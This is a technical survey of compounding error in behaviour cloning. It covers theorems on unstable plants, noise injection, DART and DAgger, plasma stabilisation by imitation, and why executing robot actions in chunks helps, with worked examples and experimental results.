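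A geometric argument suggests where the condition comes from. A randomly chosen correction points the right way half the time in one dimension, but in d dimensions it lies within 60 degrees of the right direction with probability at most e^(−d/8). A correction further off than this can remove at most 13% of the deviation, which is too little to offset a plant that doubles it. Over H steps, the expected number of corrections within 60 degrees is at most He^(−d/8), and the theorem's condition keeps this number below one half.

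Simchowitz and colleagues think the dependence on dimension is probably about right. A version of the ring policy could, in a long enough run, apply in turn a finite list of corrections that approximately covers all directions.

Since the theorem allows any policy, a better method of fitting or a better network cannot remove the problem, and neither can executing actions in blocks. The learner needs different data, which engineers can get by varying the expert's demonstrations or by letting the clone run and recording what the expert would do in the states it reaches.

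### Expert states that fill a region

Plain behaviour cloning works on unstable plants if the expert's states are spread widely enough. Simchowitz and colleagues call a distribution of states *well-spread* if some bounded convex region meets two conditions. The log probability density at any two states in the region differs by at most L times the distance between them. The probability that a state lies outside the region, or within a small fixed distance of its edge, is at most ε.

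Their Theorem 5 assumes that the expert's states are well-spread at every step after the first, that the expert's loop has exponential incremental stability with constants C and ρ, and that expert and clone are both smooth, deterministic and bounded. If the on-expert error is also small enough, and in particular below 1/L, the trajectory error is at most

cH · C²/(1 − ρ)² · (on-expert error + √ε)

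where c depends on the number of state variables and the smoothness and size of the policies. The growth with H is linear, and the theorem does not require a stable plant.

Under these conditions, a large error in a state the expert rarely visits also raises the on-expert error. A smooth clone that is badly wrong in one state is also wrong in the neighbouring states, which the expert visits with reasonable probability.

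A tight controller makes the conditions hard to meet. Suppose a single state variable is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01. Out to three standard deviations, L is 300, so the on-expert error summed over the whole run must be below about 0.003. Extending the region makes ε smaller but L larger. An expert that holds some variable at exactly zero has no density in that direction, so the theorem does not apply.

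### Disturbing the expert during recording

*Noise injection* supplies the missing variation. The version that Zhang and colleagues analyse collects all its data before fitting:

1. Choose the number of demonstrations n, the noise level σ and the share α of runs to record without noise.
2. Record αn runs of the expert in the usual way.
3. In the other runs, compute the expert's action for the current state at every step, add σz and send the sum to the plant. Here z is a fresh random vector from the ball of radius 1.
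4. Record the current state with the action the expert intended, leaving out the noise.
5. Fit the clone to all recorded pairs by ordinary behaviour cloning.

In the earlier two-variable plant, with A = diag(1.2, 0.9), B equal to the identity and K = diag(−0.7, −0.4), the first column of K remains unknown when all runs start on the second axis.

Disturbing the first action from the state (0, 1) by (0.01, −0.01) moves the plant to (0.01, 0.49) instead of (0, 0.5). The expert's intended action there is (−0.007, −0.196). The first record gives the second column of K as (0, −0.4), which accounts for (0, −0.196) of the new action. Dividing the remainder, (−0.007, 0), by 0.01 gives the first column as (−0.7, 0). One disturbance of 0.01 therefore makes the hidden gain identifiable. It would also distinguish the two plants in the previous section that had identical recordings.

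### Why the labels stay clean

Suppose the software had instead recorded the executed action, and the second disturbance had added 0.01 to the first action. The recorded action would then be 0.003, although the expert intended −0.007. The estimated gain would be 0.3 instead of −0.7, and the first variable would grow by 50% a step.

More data would average out such errors in this linear example, but more noise would not help. If each component of the noise has standard deviation σ, the first variable eventually fluctuates by about 1.15σ, and the labels contain errors of size σ. The ratio between the two is the same at every noise level, so the learner still needs the 12 samples calculated earlier for an expert with gain −0.7, whereas one disturbed step is enough with clean labels.

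### Why some runs stay undisturbed

Clean labels do not help in states that the disturbed expert never visits. Zhang and colleagues show this with the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the expert u = −x. Without noise, the expert brings the state to the origin in one step and keeps it there, but with noise, every state after the first equals the latest disturbance.

In many dimensions, random disturbances are rarely small. A uniform draw from a 20-dimensional ball falls within half the radius of the centre about once in a million draws. The recordings therefore surround the origin but do not include it. A smooth clone can match every record and still choose a wrong action at the origin, a mistake that a single undisturbed run would reveal. If the clone's slope can change at a rate of up to C_π, the error in this action can be proportional to C_πσ², and the squared trajectory error to C_π²σ⁴.

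If all the runs are disturbed, σ therefore has to be small. For such data, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound that contains the on-expert error divided by σ² plus a term proportional to σ². If the on-expert error is 0.0001 and all constants are 1, the sum of these two terms is smallest at σ = 0.1, where it equals 0.02. Adding undisturbed runs removes the second term, so σ can stay large as the fit improves, and the bound then shrinks in proportion to the on-expert error.

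### Which directions the noise has to reach

The *controllability Gramian* measures how strongly noise in the actions moves each direction of the state. For a linear plant with expert loop M = A + BK, the Gramian after t steps is

W_t = BBᵀ + MBBᵀMᵀ + M²BBᵀ(M²)ᵀ + …

with t terms. If the noise has covariance σ²I, the resulting deviations of the state have covariance σ²W_t. An eigenvector of W_t with a large eigenvalue is a direction that the noise excites easily, and an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that it cannot reach. In the two-variable example, W_t approaches 4/3 times the identity. For a nonlinear plant, Zhang and colleagues linearise plant and expert along an undisturbed run and replace the powers of M by products of the matrices at successive steps.

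The method needs less than persistent excitation, because the noise does not have to reach every direction. The clone's errors also enter the plant through its actions, and the same matrices carry them forward. This argument is exact for a linear plant. Let R be the set of states that actions can reach from the origin, and suppose the clone matches the expert on R. No controller can influence the directions outside R, so they must settle by themselves, or the expert would have failed too. The clone therefore stabilises the plant, even if it responds wrongly to deviations outside R.

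Suppose the plant with A = diag(1.2, 0.9) has a single action that affects only the first variable. The clone can't learn from noise how the expert responds to the second variable. Whatever gain b it uses for that variable, the closed loop has rows (0.5, b) and (0, 0.9), so its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.9.

The clone's gain can be less accurate in directions that the noise excites only weakly. Suppose two variables each grow by 20% a step without control, and the second action moves its variable only a hundredth as far as the first action moves its own. An expert that halves both deviations at each step needs gains of −0.7 and −70. Noise excites the second variable a hundred times less, but the loop tolerates a gain error of 50 there, compared with 0.5 for the first. At the edge of instability, the clone's action error on the disturbed recordings is therefore the same for both variables.

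In nonlinear plants, curvature moves some of the error outside the reachable directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the clone stays within ε of the expert's run, the part of its deviation outside these directions is at most of order ε². A Lipschitz clone therefore adds little error there.

They also prove that if the clone's error is small on the mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs, its derivatives must match the expert's in the excited directions. TaSIL gets this information by querying the expert at displaced states, whereas here the plant produces the displacements.

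### The bound on trajectory error

**Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues.** Suppose the plant, expert and clone are smooth, the policies are Lipschitz and the expert's loop has exponential incremental stability. If half of the runs contain noise and σ is below a limit set by the smoothness constants, then

trajectory error ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × error on the mixed recordings

Both errors are sums of squares over T steps, and the constant depends polynomially on the stability and Lipschitz constants. The plant may be unstable without control, which is consistent with Theorem 4 because the recordings no longer come from the expert's ordinary operation.

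Doubling σ within the permitted range cuts the bound to a quarter. A finer version of the bound adds the error on undisturbed runs, multiplied by a constant that does not depend on T, to T times the expected number of steps at which the clone's action error exceeds a threshold proportional to σ. Once such errors are rare enough, extra noise helps little, and the accuracy of the fit on undisturbed runs determines the result.

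### Tests on two simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six actions, and on a simulated humanoid. The experts were neural networks that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 300 steps. For each setting, Zhang's team trained five clones and evaluated each clone on 100 runs.

The researchers left half the runs undisturbed and, on HalfCheetah, tried noise levels of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the rest. The largest changes each action by about 0.4, within a permitted range of −1 to 1. Large noise improved the clone substantially, and it then performed as well as DAgger and DART. For the humanoid, they tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. They went no higher because the disturbed expert sometimes fell over, which ended the run, and at 0.25 the recordings were already down to 80% of their full length. Noise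 injection reliably improved the humanoid clone, whereas DAgger and DART could do worse. The researchers attribute this to poor runs by the unfinished clones in DAgger and to badly shaped noise in DART.

A second test, on HalfCheetah, used only disturbed runs. At noise levels of 0.5 and 1, clones trained on the intended actions did well, while those trained on the executed actions failed badly. A third test fixed the noise at 0.5 and varied the share of undisturbed runs (0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%). Mixing disturbed and undisturbed runs helped, but the exact share made little difference once there were enough disturbed runs.

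These results support the theory's claims about clean labels and large noise. The ranking against DAgger and DART is less certain, because it covers only two tasks and the researchers chose the noise level from a range.

### Fitting the noise to the clone

DART is an older form of noise injection that adapts the noise to the clone's mistakes. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, repeat the following steps:

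1. Record a batch of demonstrations with the current noise distribution, keeping the intended actions as labels.
2. Fit a clone to all demonstrations so far.
3. Compute the clone's action errors on recorded states and take the average of their products as a covariance matrix.
4. Scale this matrix so that the total noise over a run matches a guess of the finished clone's total error, and use it for the next batch.

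If the clone's mean squared errors on two actions are 0.0004 and 0.0001, and the guessed total error is 0.001 per step, the noise in the next demonstrations has variances 0.0008 and 0.0002. The expert then demonstrates how to recover from mistakes like those the clone is expected to make.

With DART, the expert has to control a plant that does not respond exactly as commanded. Laskey and colleagues argue that people find this easier than judging the clone's behaviour from outside, because the states stay close to normal operation. Four people gave the demonstrations in a test where a Toyota robot had to push clutter aside to grasp an object. Clones trained with DART performed 62% better on average than ordinary clones.

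DART's weakness is that it measures the clone's errors only in states already recorded. In the two-variable example, a first batch without noise would give a clone with zero error. DART would then set its noise covariance to zero and never disturb the missing direction, so the initial noise has to disturb that direction. Adding noise of equal size to all actions avoids this dependence.

### Asking about the states the clone visits

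In DAgger, the clone's own runs determine what the expert is asked. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the algorithm as follows:

1. Record the expert and fit a first clone.
2. Run the plant under a mixture in which the expert chooses the action with probability β and the clone otherwise.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in every state of these runs.
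4. Add the answers to all earlier data, fit a new clone and return to step 2 with a smaller β.
5. After the last round, keep the clone that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

In the expert-loop form of the error recursion, the clone deviates from the expert's trajectory only because of its errors in the states it visits, which are the errors DAgger measures. If these errors never exceed δ, the clone's trajectory stays within J‖B‖δ of the expert's, with J as before.

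For discrete actions, Ross and colleagues prove that enough rounds produce a clone with an extra cost of at most

uTε + a constant

Here ε bounds the rate at which the best available policy disagrees with the expert on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the main term is 5, while the T²ε bound for ordinary cloning is 1,000. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, which makes the main term as large as the cloning bound. The number of rounds in the proof is roughly proportional to uT, although people use far fewer in practice.

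#### The unfinished clone in control

DAgger gets informative data because an inaccurate clone strays from the expert's trajectory. In the earlier one-variable example, the clone's action error grows from 0.0015 to 0.15 within 95 steps once the clone controls the plant. On real equipment, the same growth could end in a collision or a fall before the expert's answers are of any use. Laskey and colleagues found that, during training on a simulated humanoid, DAgger's policies earned 80% less reward than the expert, whereas DART's disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5%.

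Letting the expert take some of the actions reduces the danger. Suppose that at each step a clone multiplies deviations by 1.1 and the expert multiplies them by 0.5. If each acts half the time, a typical deviation shrinks by about 26% per step. It grows if the expert acts less than about 12% of the time.

| Method | Who acts during recording | What the expert must do | Does the clone need to run the plant? |
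|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | Perform the task | No |
| Noise injection | Expert with fixed noise | Recover from disturbances | No |
| DART | Expert with adapted noise | Recover, over several rounds | No |
| DAgger | Clone, or clone and expert in turn | Label states that the clone chose | Yes |

Labelling is easy for a software controller, but a person has to say how far to turn the wheel in a car that is not responding to them. Laskey and colleagues cite evidence that people find this difficult.

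### Plasma control as a test case

Two recent studies compare these approaches on a plasma, an unstable plant with a very large state. A plasma is a gas of charged particles, and the Vlasov–Poisson equations describe how its density over positions and velocities changes under the electric field that the particles create. Two opposing streams of particles can be in equilibrium, but slight ripples in their density grow exponentially. The expert applies an external field that exactly cancels the plasma's own field. The particles then move freely, the ripples mix across velocities and the plasma's field dies out. Calculating the external field requires more detail about the plasma than a real device can measure, so the clone has to work from a few density sensors.

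#### A guarantee that weakens with time

*Provable imitation learning for control of instability in partially-observed Vlasov–Poisson equations* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) proves a bound on the squared electric field under an ordinary clone. The bound is a decaying term plus the clone's error multiplied by a function of time that may grow exponentially, so a small enough error guarantees stability for a limited time.

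One study simulated a one-dimensional plasma for 80 time units, using four sensors and a memory of the last 50 measurements. The clone kept the plasma stable until about time 70 with exact measurements and about time 50 with noisy ones. A controller that reconstructed the field from only the current four readings diverged at about time 40, even with exact measurements. The study left open whether the exponential factor was unavoidable.

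#### Exponential and polynomial growth

In *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, Xia, Li and Mou (2026) consider a plasma in which ripples of two wavelengths are unstable, but the expert's runs contain only the longer ripple. Their clone correctly cancels the field of the longer ripple, but it does not respond to the shorter ripple and adds a constant push of size ε to it.

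The clone's action error on the expert's states is ε, but the shorter ripple grows at 0.257 per time unit, doubling about every 2.7 units. If ε = 0.000001 and the constants are 1, the ripple reaches size 1 after about 54 time units. The theorem shows that a clone with a tiny error can fail, but unlike Theorem 4, it does not show that every method must produce such a clone.

Xia and colleagues contrast this with a finite-dimensional linear plant, for which they prove that a small cloning error guarantees stability if the expert's states vary in every direction. The states in the plasma demonstrations do not. The two-variable example fails in the same way as the plasma, although it is linear and finite-dimensional. Unlike a finite-dimensional state, an infinite-dimensional one cannot vary by a fixed minimum amount in every direction while keeping a finite total variance, so full coverage in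 this sense is impossible for a plasma.

Their second theorem measures the clone's error on its own runs, as DAgger does. If the root of this summed squared error is ε, then with a fixed high probability the electric field is at most a decaying term plus a constant times

√ε · (1 + t)⁹

for times up to a constant times ε^(−2/9). Polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth in the long run, but the ninth power makes the bound very weak in practice. With all constants equal to 1 and ε = 10⁻¹⁸, the second term already reaches 1 at time 9. It overtakes the time at which the bad clone fails only when ε is below about 10⁻⁴⁷. The theorem therefore settles what kind of growth is possible, while the practical case for DAgger rests on the simulations.

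#### Results of the simulations

Xia and colleagues compared controllers from 60 starting conditions. The three clones in the table each used 1,200 runs. For DAgger, they trained a first clone on 400 expert runs, then collected 800 more runs in which the clone acted with probability 0.6 and the expert otherwise. The last column gives the average time at which the electric energy reached 1, counting from time 20 onwards and stopping at 80.

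| Controller | Median electric energy at time 60 | Average time until energy reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0000004 | 80.0 |
| Field reconstructed from current readings | 2.47 | 40.2 |
| Clone, ordinary expert runs | 0.75 | 61.3 |
| Clone, 400 ordinary and 800 disturbed runs | 0.62 | 61.4 |
| Clone after one round of DAgger | 0.034 | 74.8 |

DAgger cut the median energy by about 95% compared with either of the other clones, but it did not reproduce the expert's stability. The remaining energy was more than 80,000 times the expert's, and a second round did not reduce it further. In a different instability, caused by a small group of fast particles, DAgger reduced the median energy from 9.79 to 0.38.

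Noise injection did poorly here, but this may not contradict the robot experiments, because the noise was very weak. Its standard deviation was 0.2% of the normal variation in the expert's action, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger noise worked better. Their theory also assumes that the clone sees the whole state, whereas here it had to infer the plasma's condition from four sensors. The comparison shows that weak noise is not a substitute for DAgger in this problem, but the researchers report no results for stronger noise.

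Collecting the DAgger data also relied on the simulator. Xia and colleagues discarded the rest of a run if the energy exceeded 0.0001 after time 30, so that the clone would not learn from unrecoverable states. In a fusion device, another controller would have to rescue the plasma at that point.

### The price of noise on real equipment

During noise injection, a stable controller still runs the system, so engineers can limit the noise's effect in advance. With the stability constants from the earlier example, C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, disturbances of size up to σ move the state by at most 20σ. If a machine must stay within 0.1 of its undisturbed path, engineers can inject noise of up to 0.005. They cannot set a comparable limit for a clone whose stability is unknown.

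Reducing the noise for safety makes the demonstrations less informative. In the two-variable example, suppose the recorded actions contain measurement errors of 0.001. The learner again needs about 12 samples at a noise level of 0.001, but about 1,200 at 0.0001. A weak expert makes this trade-off worse because the same noise pushes the plant further from its target.

Some tasks tolerate little noise. Zhang and colleagues doubt that equal noise in all actions suits highly dexterous robots, which can drop an object after a small slip. Human experts who feel the disturbance may also change how they operate the machine. Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the noise does not affect the expert's policy.

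The guarantees also depend on smoothness. Noise reveals the expert's response only in the region it reaches, and the theory extends that response to nearby states by assuming that its slope changes gradually. Model predictive controllers often break this assumption because their response can change abruptly where a steering or speed limit takes effect. If the noise never carries the plant across such a boundary, the recordings do not show the change. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to piecewise smooth policies, but they have not proved it.

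## Executing several actions before looking again

If the plant settles without a controller, engineers can reduce compounding error without changing the demonstrations. They train the clone to predict a block of future actions from one observation, and the clone executes several of them before it observes the state again. Roboticists call this *action chunking*. The *predicted length* is the number of actions in the block, and the *executed length* is the number the clone executes before it predicts again. A clone might predict 16 actions, execute 8 and discard the rest. With an executed length of 1, it uses only the first action of each block, so it responds to the state at every step like an ordinary clone.

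Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, note that nearly every large robot policy of recent years executes actions in blocks. This is surprising to a control engineer, because the policy doesn't correct for a disturbance in the middle of a block until the block ends. Researchers agree that the practice often helps but disagree about why.

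### Why less feedback can stabilise a clone

Feedback does harm when the clone responds wrongly to a deviation. A clone that observes the state before every action repeats the wrong response at every step, and the deviation may be larger each time. A clone that executes actions in blocks responds only once per block. If the plant is open-loop stable, the effect of the wrong response then fades during the rest of the block.

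Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem by treating each block as the result of a simulation. The clone has a policy π̂ and an implicit model f̂ of the plant. Starting from the observed state, it runs π̂ on f̂ for ℓ steps and outputs the resulting actions. Most real networks output the block directly, so f̂ describes their predictions and is not a separate component. The theorem makes three assumptions:

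1. The real plant has exponential incremental stability without a controller, with constants C and ρ.
2. The policy π̂ stabilises the implicit model f̂ with the same constants.
3. The policy is L-Lipschitz.

The implicit model doesn't have to resemble the real plant. To see why, take two runs of the clone that are a distance D apart at the start of a block. In the simulation, the two runs are at most Cρ^s D apart after s steps, so the actions at that point in the block differ by at most LCρ^s D. Putting these differences into the stability inequality of the real plant bounds the distance at the end of the block by

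(Cρ^ℓ + LC²ℓρ^(ℓ−1)) D

The first term is the fading effect of the initial distance, and the second is that of the clone's different actions. Because ρ^(ℓ−1) shrinks faster than ℓ grows, a long enough block makes the whole factor smaller than 1. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, blocks of 52 or more steps are long enough. Doubling C raises the required length only to 68, whereas a plant with ρ = 0.5 needs six steps.

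**Proposition 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues.** Under the three assumptions, the clone and the real plant together have exponential incremental stability with rate √ρ if the executed length satisfies

ℓ > log(p(L, C)) / log(1/ρ)

where p is a polynomial.

Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, with such a block length, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the on-expert error. The constant depends on L, C and ρ but not on the length of the run.

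Here the on-expert error compares whole predicted blocks with the expert's actions, starting from states on the expert's path. The theorem doesn't contradict the lower bounds for stable plants, which cover only policies without memory. A policy that executes several actions before looking again has memory, because in the middle of a block its action depends on an earlier state and on the position in the block. The bounds still apply to a clone that predicts long blocks but replans at every step, since that clone is a policy without memory.

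The required lengths grow only logarithmically with L and C, which is why Zhang and colleagues call them short, but they also grow in proportion to 1/log(1/ρ), so they are long for a plant that settles slowly. The second assumption is also a weakness, because ordinary training does not ensure that a network's predictions correspond to any stable simulated loop. Zhang and colleagues suggest enforcing the assumption by adding a penalty during fitting or using a layered controller.

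### A clone fitted to the wrong plant

The two plants with identical recordings, from the section on stable plants, give a numerical example. At μ = 0.4, suppose the clone has learned the expert and the dynamics of plant 2 but controls plant 1. All three assumptions hold, because the clone matches every recording exactly, its simulated loop is stable, and plant 1 is stable without control.

If the initial error has size 1 on the first axis, the expert of plant 2 would remove it in one step with an action of 0.9. The clone therefore predicts 0.9 for the first action and zero for the rest of the block. On plant 1, that action pushes the state the wrong way, to (2.3, −0.6). If the clone replans at every step, it repeats the mistake and multiplies the error by 2.3 each time.

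If it executes the whole block, plant 1 runs without control for the remaining k = ℓ − 1 steps. The error on the first axis at the end of the block is

2.3(0.8^k) + 1.02k(0.8^(k−1))

The second variable is also off target by then, but the clone corrects it just as the expert of plant 1 would, without disturbing the first. The expression is therefore the exact factor by which each block multiplies the error.

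| Executed length | Factor per block | Equivalent factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.35 | 1.11 |
| 14 | 1.04 | 1.003 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.953 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.911 |

The clone becomes stable when it executes actions in blocks of 15. Shorter blocks only slow the divergence, but the delay can be useful. An initial error of 0.001 grows past 1 after nine steps if the clone replans at every step, and after 58 steps with blocks of eight. Even with blocks of 15, the error triples within the first four steps before it fades.

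On an unstable plant, the effect reverses. For example, a clone with the expert's exact gain of −0.7 on the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) halves the deviation at every step if it replans each time. If its implicit model has a growth factor of 1.1 instead of 1.2, it predicts that its corrections will work faster than they do, so the later actions in a block are too weak. With blocks of 11 steps, each block multiplies the deviation by 0.93. With blocks of 12, the factor is 1.11 and the loop is unstable, because the modest error in the clone's predictions has had enough time to grow.

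### Tests on a robot arm and a running robot

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation on tool hang, a simulated task from the robomimic benchmark that involves high-precision insertion. They trained a deterministic expert that acts on the full state and recorded 100 of its runs. They then fitted clones with different predicted lengths and ran each clone with different executed lengths.

Executing slightly longer blocks of actions greatly increased the success rate, while changing the predicted length had only a small and temporary effect, so the main benefit did not come from what the network learned by predicting further ahead. The expert was deterministic and the clone saw the full state, so the benefit could not come from hidden information or variety in human behaviour either. With 50 demonstrations, injecting noise into the expert's actions and executing blocks worked well together.

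Robot arms usually have a low-level controller that follows position commands, which makes the arm behave roughly like a stable plant. The simulated runner HalfCheetah has no such controller and is unstable without feedback. Executing blocks of actions on HalfCheetah failed badly, as the theory predicts. This contrast supports the explanation based on stability, although a running robot and a robot arm differ in many other ways.

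### Measuring whether errors fade

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Aryan Goyal examined the first assumption directly in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. The tasks came from three benchmarks and ranged from lifting an object to opening a kitchen cabinet. The test at each state had four steps:

1. Add a random error to the part of the next action that moves the gripper through space. Its size matches the typical action error of a trained policy on held-out demonstrations.
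2. Either replay the remaining recorded actions without feedback, or let the policy replan at every step.
3. Record the distance to an undisturbed run at every step. When the policy replans, both runs use the same random draws, so that only the added error separates them.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this distance over a window of K steps. The slope is the rate at which the error grows or shrinks.

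Goyal averaged the slope over eight disturbed runs. A state counts as stable if the average rate would at least halve the error over the window, and as unstable if it would at least double the error. The rate must also be clearly distinguishable from the variation between runs. All other states count as unresolved. The table gives the share of states in each category for four tasks, with starting states and replayed actions taken from demonstrations.

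| Task | Stable, K = 24 | Unstable, K = 24 | Stable, K = 8 | Unstable, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Tool hang | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Open cabinet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% |

Across all tasks and sources of states, the stable share never exceeded 7% over either window. The unstable share was 3% to 31% over 24 steps and 40% to 85% over eight steps. Goyal attributes this difference to the error curve, which rises quickly for a few steps as the disturbed run moves away, then stays roughly level. The short window mostly captures the initial rise, while the long one averages the rise with the plateau.

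Replanning did not reliably remove the error either. It turned many unstable states into unresolved ones, but only 3 to 88 states per task counted as stable. Almost no states had an error that grew during replay but shrank with replanning. The task-specific policies had learned from demonstrations without disturbances, so their training data contained few examples of recovery.

These measurements do not strictly refute the theorem's assumption, because exponential stability permits temporary growth. On plant 1 from the example above, an action error on the first axis produces a deviation that doubles within four steps and takes 12 steps to fall below its original size. The same test would be inconclusive for this plant over eight steps but would classify it as stable over 24.

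The results over 24 steps are harder to reconcile with the theorem. They do not rule out errors that shrink by less than about 3% a step, which would fall in the unresolved group. But with ρ = 0.98, C = 2 and L = 1, the bound derived above guarantees stability only for blocks of at least 362 steps, and the task-specific policies that Goyal tested predict eight actions at a time. Shorter blocks might still work, because the bound is only a sufficient condition, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

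The test introduces one error and follows it, so it cannot show how errors from successive blocks add up. It does not determine the best number of actions to execute before looking again or measure the effect on task success. The labels depend on the chosen threshold, although stable states remained uncommon when the required change was a factor of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2.

The growth rate varies considerably between states of the same task, so a fixed block length may be a poor choice. Goyal trained a network to distinguish stable from unstable states using camera images and the robot's joint readings. For replayed actions, the network ranked a random unstable state above a random stable one 63% to 94% of the time across the demonstration and policy-visited states with enough stable examples. It was much worse at predicting the growth rate itself. A controller could use such a classifier to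 decide when to replan, but Goyal did not test this.

### Delayed reactions and implicit ensembles

Lazzati and colleagues asked whether executing whole blocks is necessary. They compared it with a *delayed policy*, which computes a new action at every step, as an ordinary clone does, but from an observation made several steps earlier. With a delay of five, the clone predicts a block from the observation five steps ago and executes the sixth action in it.

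The delayed policy did better than executing actions in blocks on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. It did worse on four tasks from robomimic, most clearly on tool hang. The table shows success rates in per cent, using the best delay or block length for each method.

| Task | Replan every step | Blocks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Ensemble with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
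| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Tool hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

Lazzati and colleagues explain the gap on robomimic by noting that a network trained on blocks learns to predict the same action from many observations, including the current and previous ones. They regard these predictions as an *implicit ensemble*, a group of predictors whose individual errors partly cancel. A policy that picks a random delay at every step uses all of these predictions without executing blocks, and its success rate came close to that of blocks on every task. Training several networks independently and combining their predictions improved the results further. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the random-delay policy matched or exceeded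 the policy with blocks, while a fixed delay fell short overall.

Their theory separates the effect of old observations from that of infrequent planning. Under its assumptions, a deviation persists on the plant but does not grow by itself, and the policy's action changes by no more than the state does. An ordinary clone can then double its deviation at every step. If the policy instead executes k actions before looking again, an initial deviation e changes each action by at most e, so the deviation is at most (k + 1)e at the end of the block. For k = 10, the deviation grows by at most a factor of 11 per block, which is equivalent to 27% per step instead of 100%. Lazzati and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for delayed policies.

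This assumption is weaker than Zhang and colleagues', and so is the conclusion, because the bound still grows exponentially if k is fixed. The assumption is closer to the plateau that Goyal measured, but it does not allow for the initial rise.

The success of delayed policies is also compatible with the stability account. In the example with the wrong plant, the harmful action is the clone's immediate response to an error on the first axis, which a delayed clone never executes. With a delay of one step, the clone's error on plant 1 still grows by about 6% a step, because the clone continues to cancel part of the plant's internal feedback. With a delay of two steps, the loop is stable and the error eventually shrinks by about 7% a step. Blocks need a length of 15 to stabilise the loop here. In both cases, the clone reacts less to its own recent errors, and the plant's internal feedback corrects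 them instead.

The same ambiguity affects the experiment with random delays. Choosing among ten delays combines ten predictors, but it also makes the clone respond to the current observation only a tenth of the time. The independently trained networks are better evidence for an ensemble effect, because they improved the results even with ordinary blocks.

Lazzati and colleagues ran their experiments at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies performed as well as blocks of actions only when the researchers treated each group of five actions as a single action. The researchers suggest that people adjust their movements only a few times per second, so at high rates several consecutive actions belong to the same adjustment.

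### Experts with hidden information

The third explanation is that people often act on information that is not in the current observation, such as how long they have waited. Suppose a demonstrator always pauses for nine steps before closing the gripper on the tenth. A clone that receives only the current image has no record of how many steps have passed, so at best it learns to close the gripper with a probability of 10% at each step. It then closes the gripper too early 61% of the time and is still waiting after 30 steps about 4% of the time. A clone that predicts the whole pause as one block can reproduce it exactly.

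Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this by changing the expert in a simulated task where a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. They wrote a scripted expert whose actions depend only on the last two observations, which the clone also sees. They then made a second version with pauses of hidden length, a hidden plan and repeated alignment movements. A person provided a third set of demonstrations. The clones always predicted 15 actions at a time, and the number they executed before looking again ranged from 1 to 15.

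Clones of the person and of the script with hidden information succeeded most often when they executed an intermediate number of actions before replanning. The clone of the simple script did best when it replanned at every step, and its success declined almost steadily as it executed more actions at a time. Three other tasks showed the same contrast between human and scripted experts.

Two further interventions tested whether compounding error could account for these results:

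- *More data.* With 100 demonstrations from the simple script, an executed length of 4 was best. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the optimum was close to 1.
- *Corrections.* In three rounds of a human-gated form of DAgger, the researchers identified where each failed run went wrong and had the expert continue from there. This shifted the optimum slightly towards shorter blocks for the simple script, and not noticeably for the script with hidden information.

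Zeng and colleagues also tried noise injection with the more complex script. Some success rates improved, but shorter blocks did not clearly do better than longer ones. The researchers don't consider this a clean test, partly because the later actions in a recorded block follow disturbances that are not in the clone's input.

If missing information is the problem, giving the clone a longer history should reduce its need for blocks. This happened in all four simulated tasks. In the furniture task with 1,000 demonstrations from the complex script, clones that saw 12 to 20 past frames reached 93.2% with executed lengths below 4. The best clone with two frames reached 90.6% with an executed length of 6.

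Two tasks on real robots gave similar results. In one, a robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. When the policy executed 8 actions before looking again instead of 2, the success rate rose from 50% to 75% with two frames of history but fell from 90% to 60% with eight. In the other task, sliding a paper slip into a small bag, the same change raised the success rate from 60% to 80% with two frames and lowered it from 85% to 55% with eight. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the reversal in both tasks is hard to explain by stability alone. Stability would favour longer blocks of actions whatever the history, unless the longer history also made the clone's responses to deviations more accurate.

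### How much of the gain stability explains

Zhang and colleagues' tool-hang result seems to contradict these findings, because longer blocks helped even though the expert had no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the small number of demonstrations, and an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. They argue that keeping only the successful runs from such an expert makes the recorded behaviour depend on more than the current state. That argument does not hold for a deterministic expert that acts on the full state, since discarding runs does not change the action recorded in any particular state.

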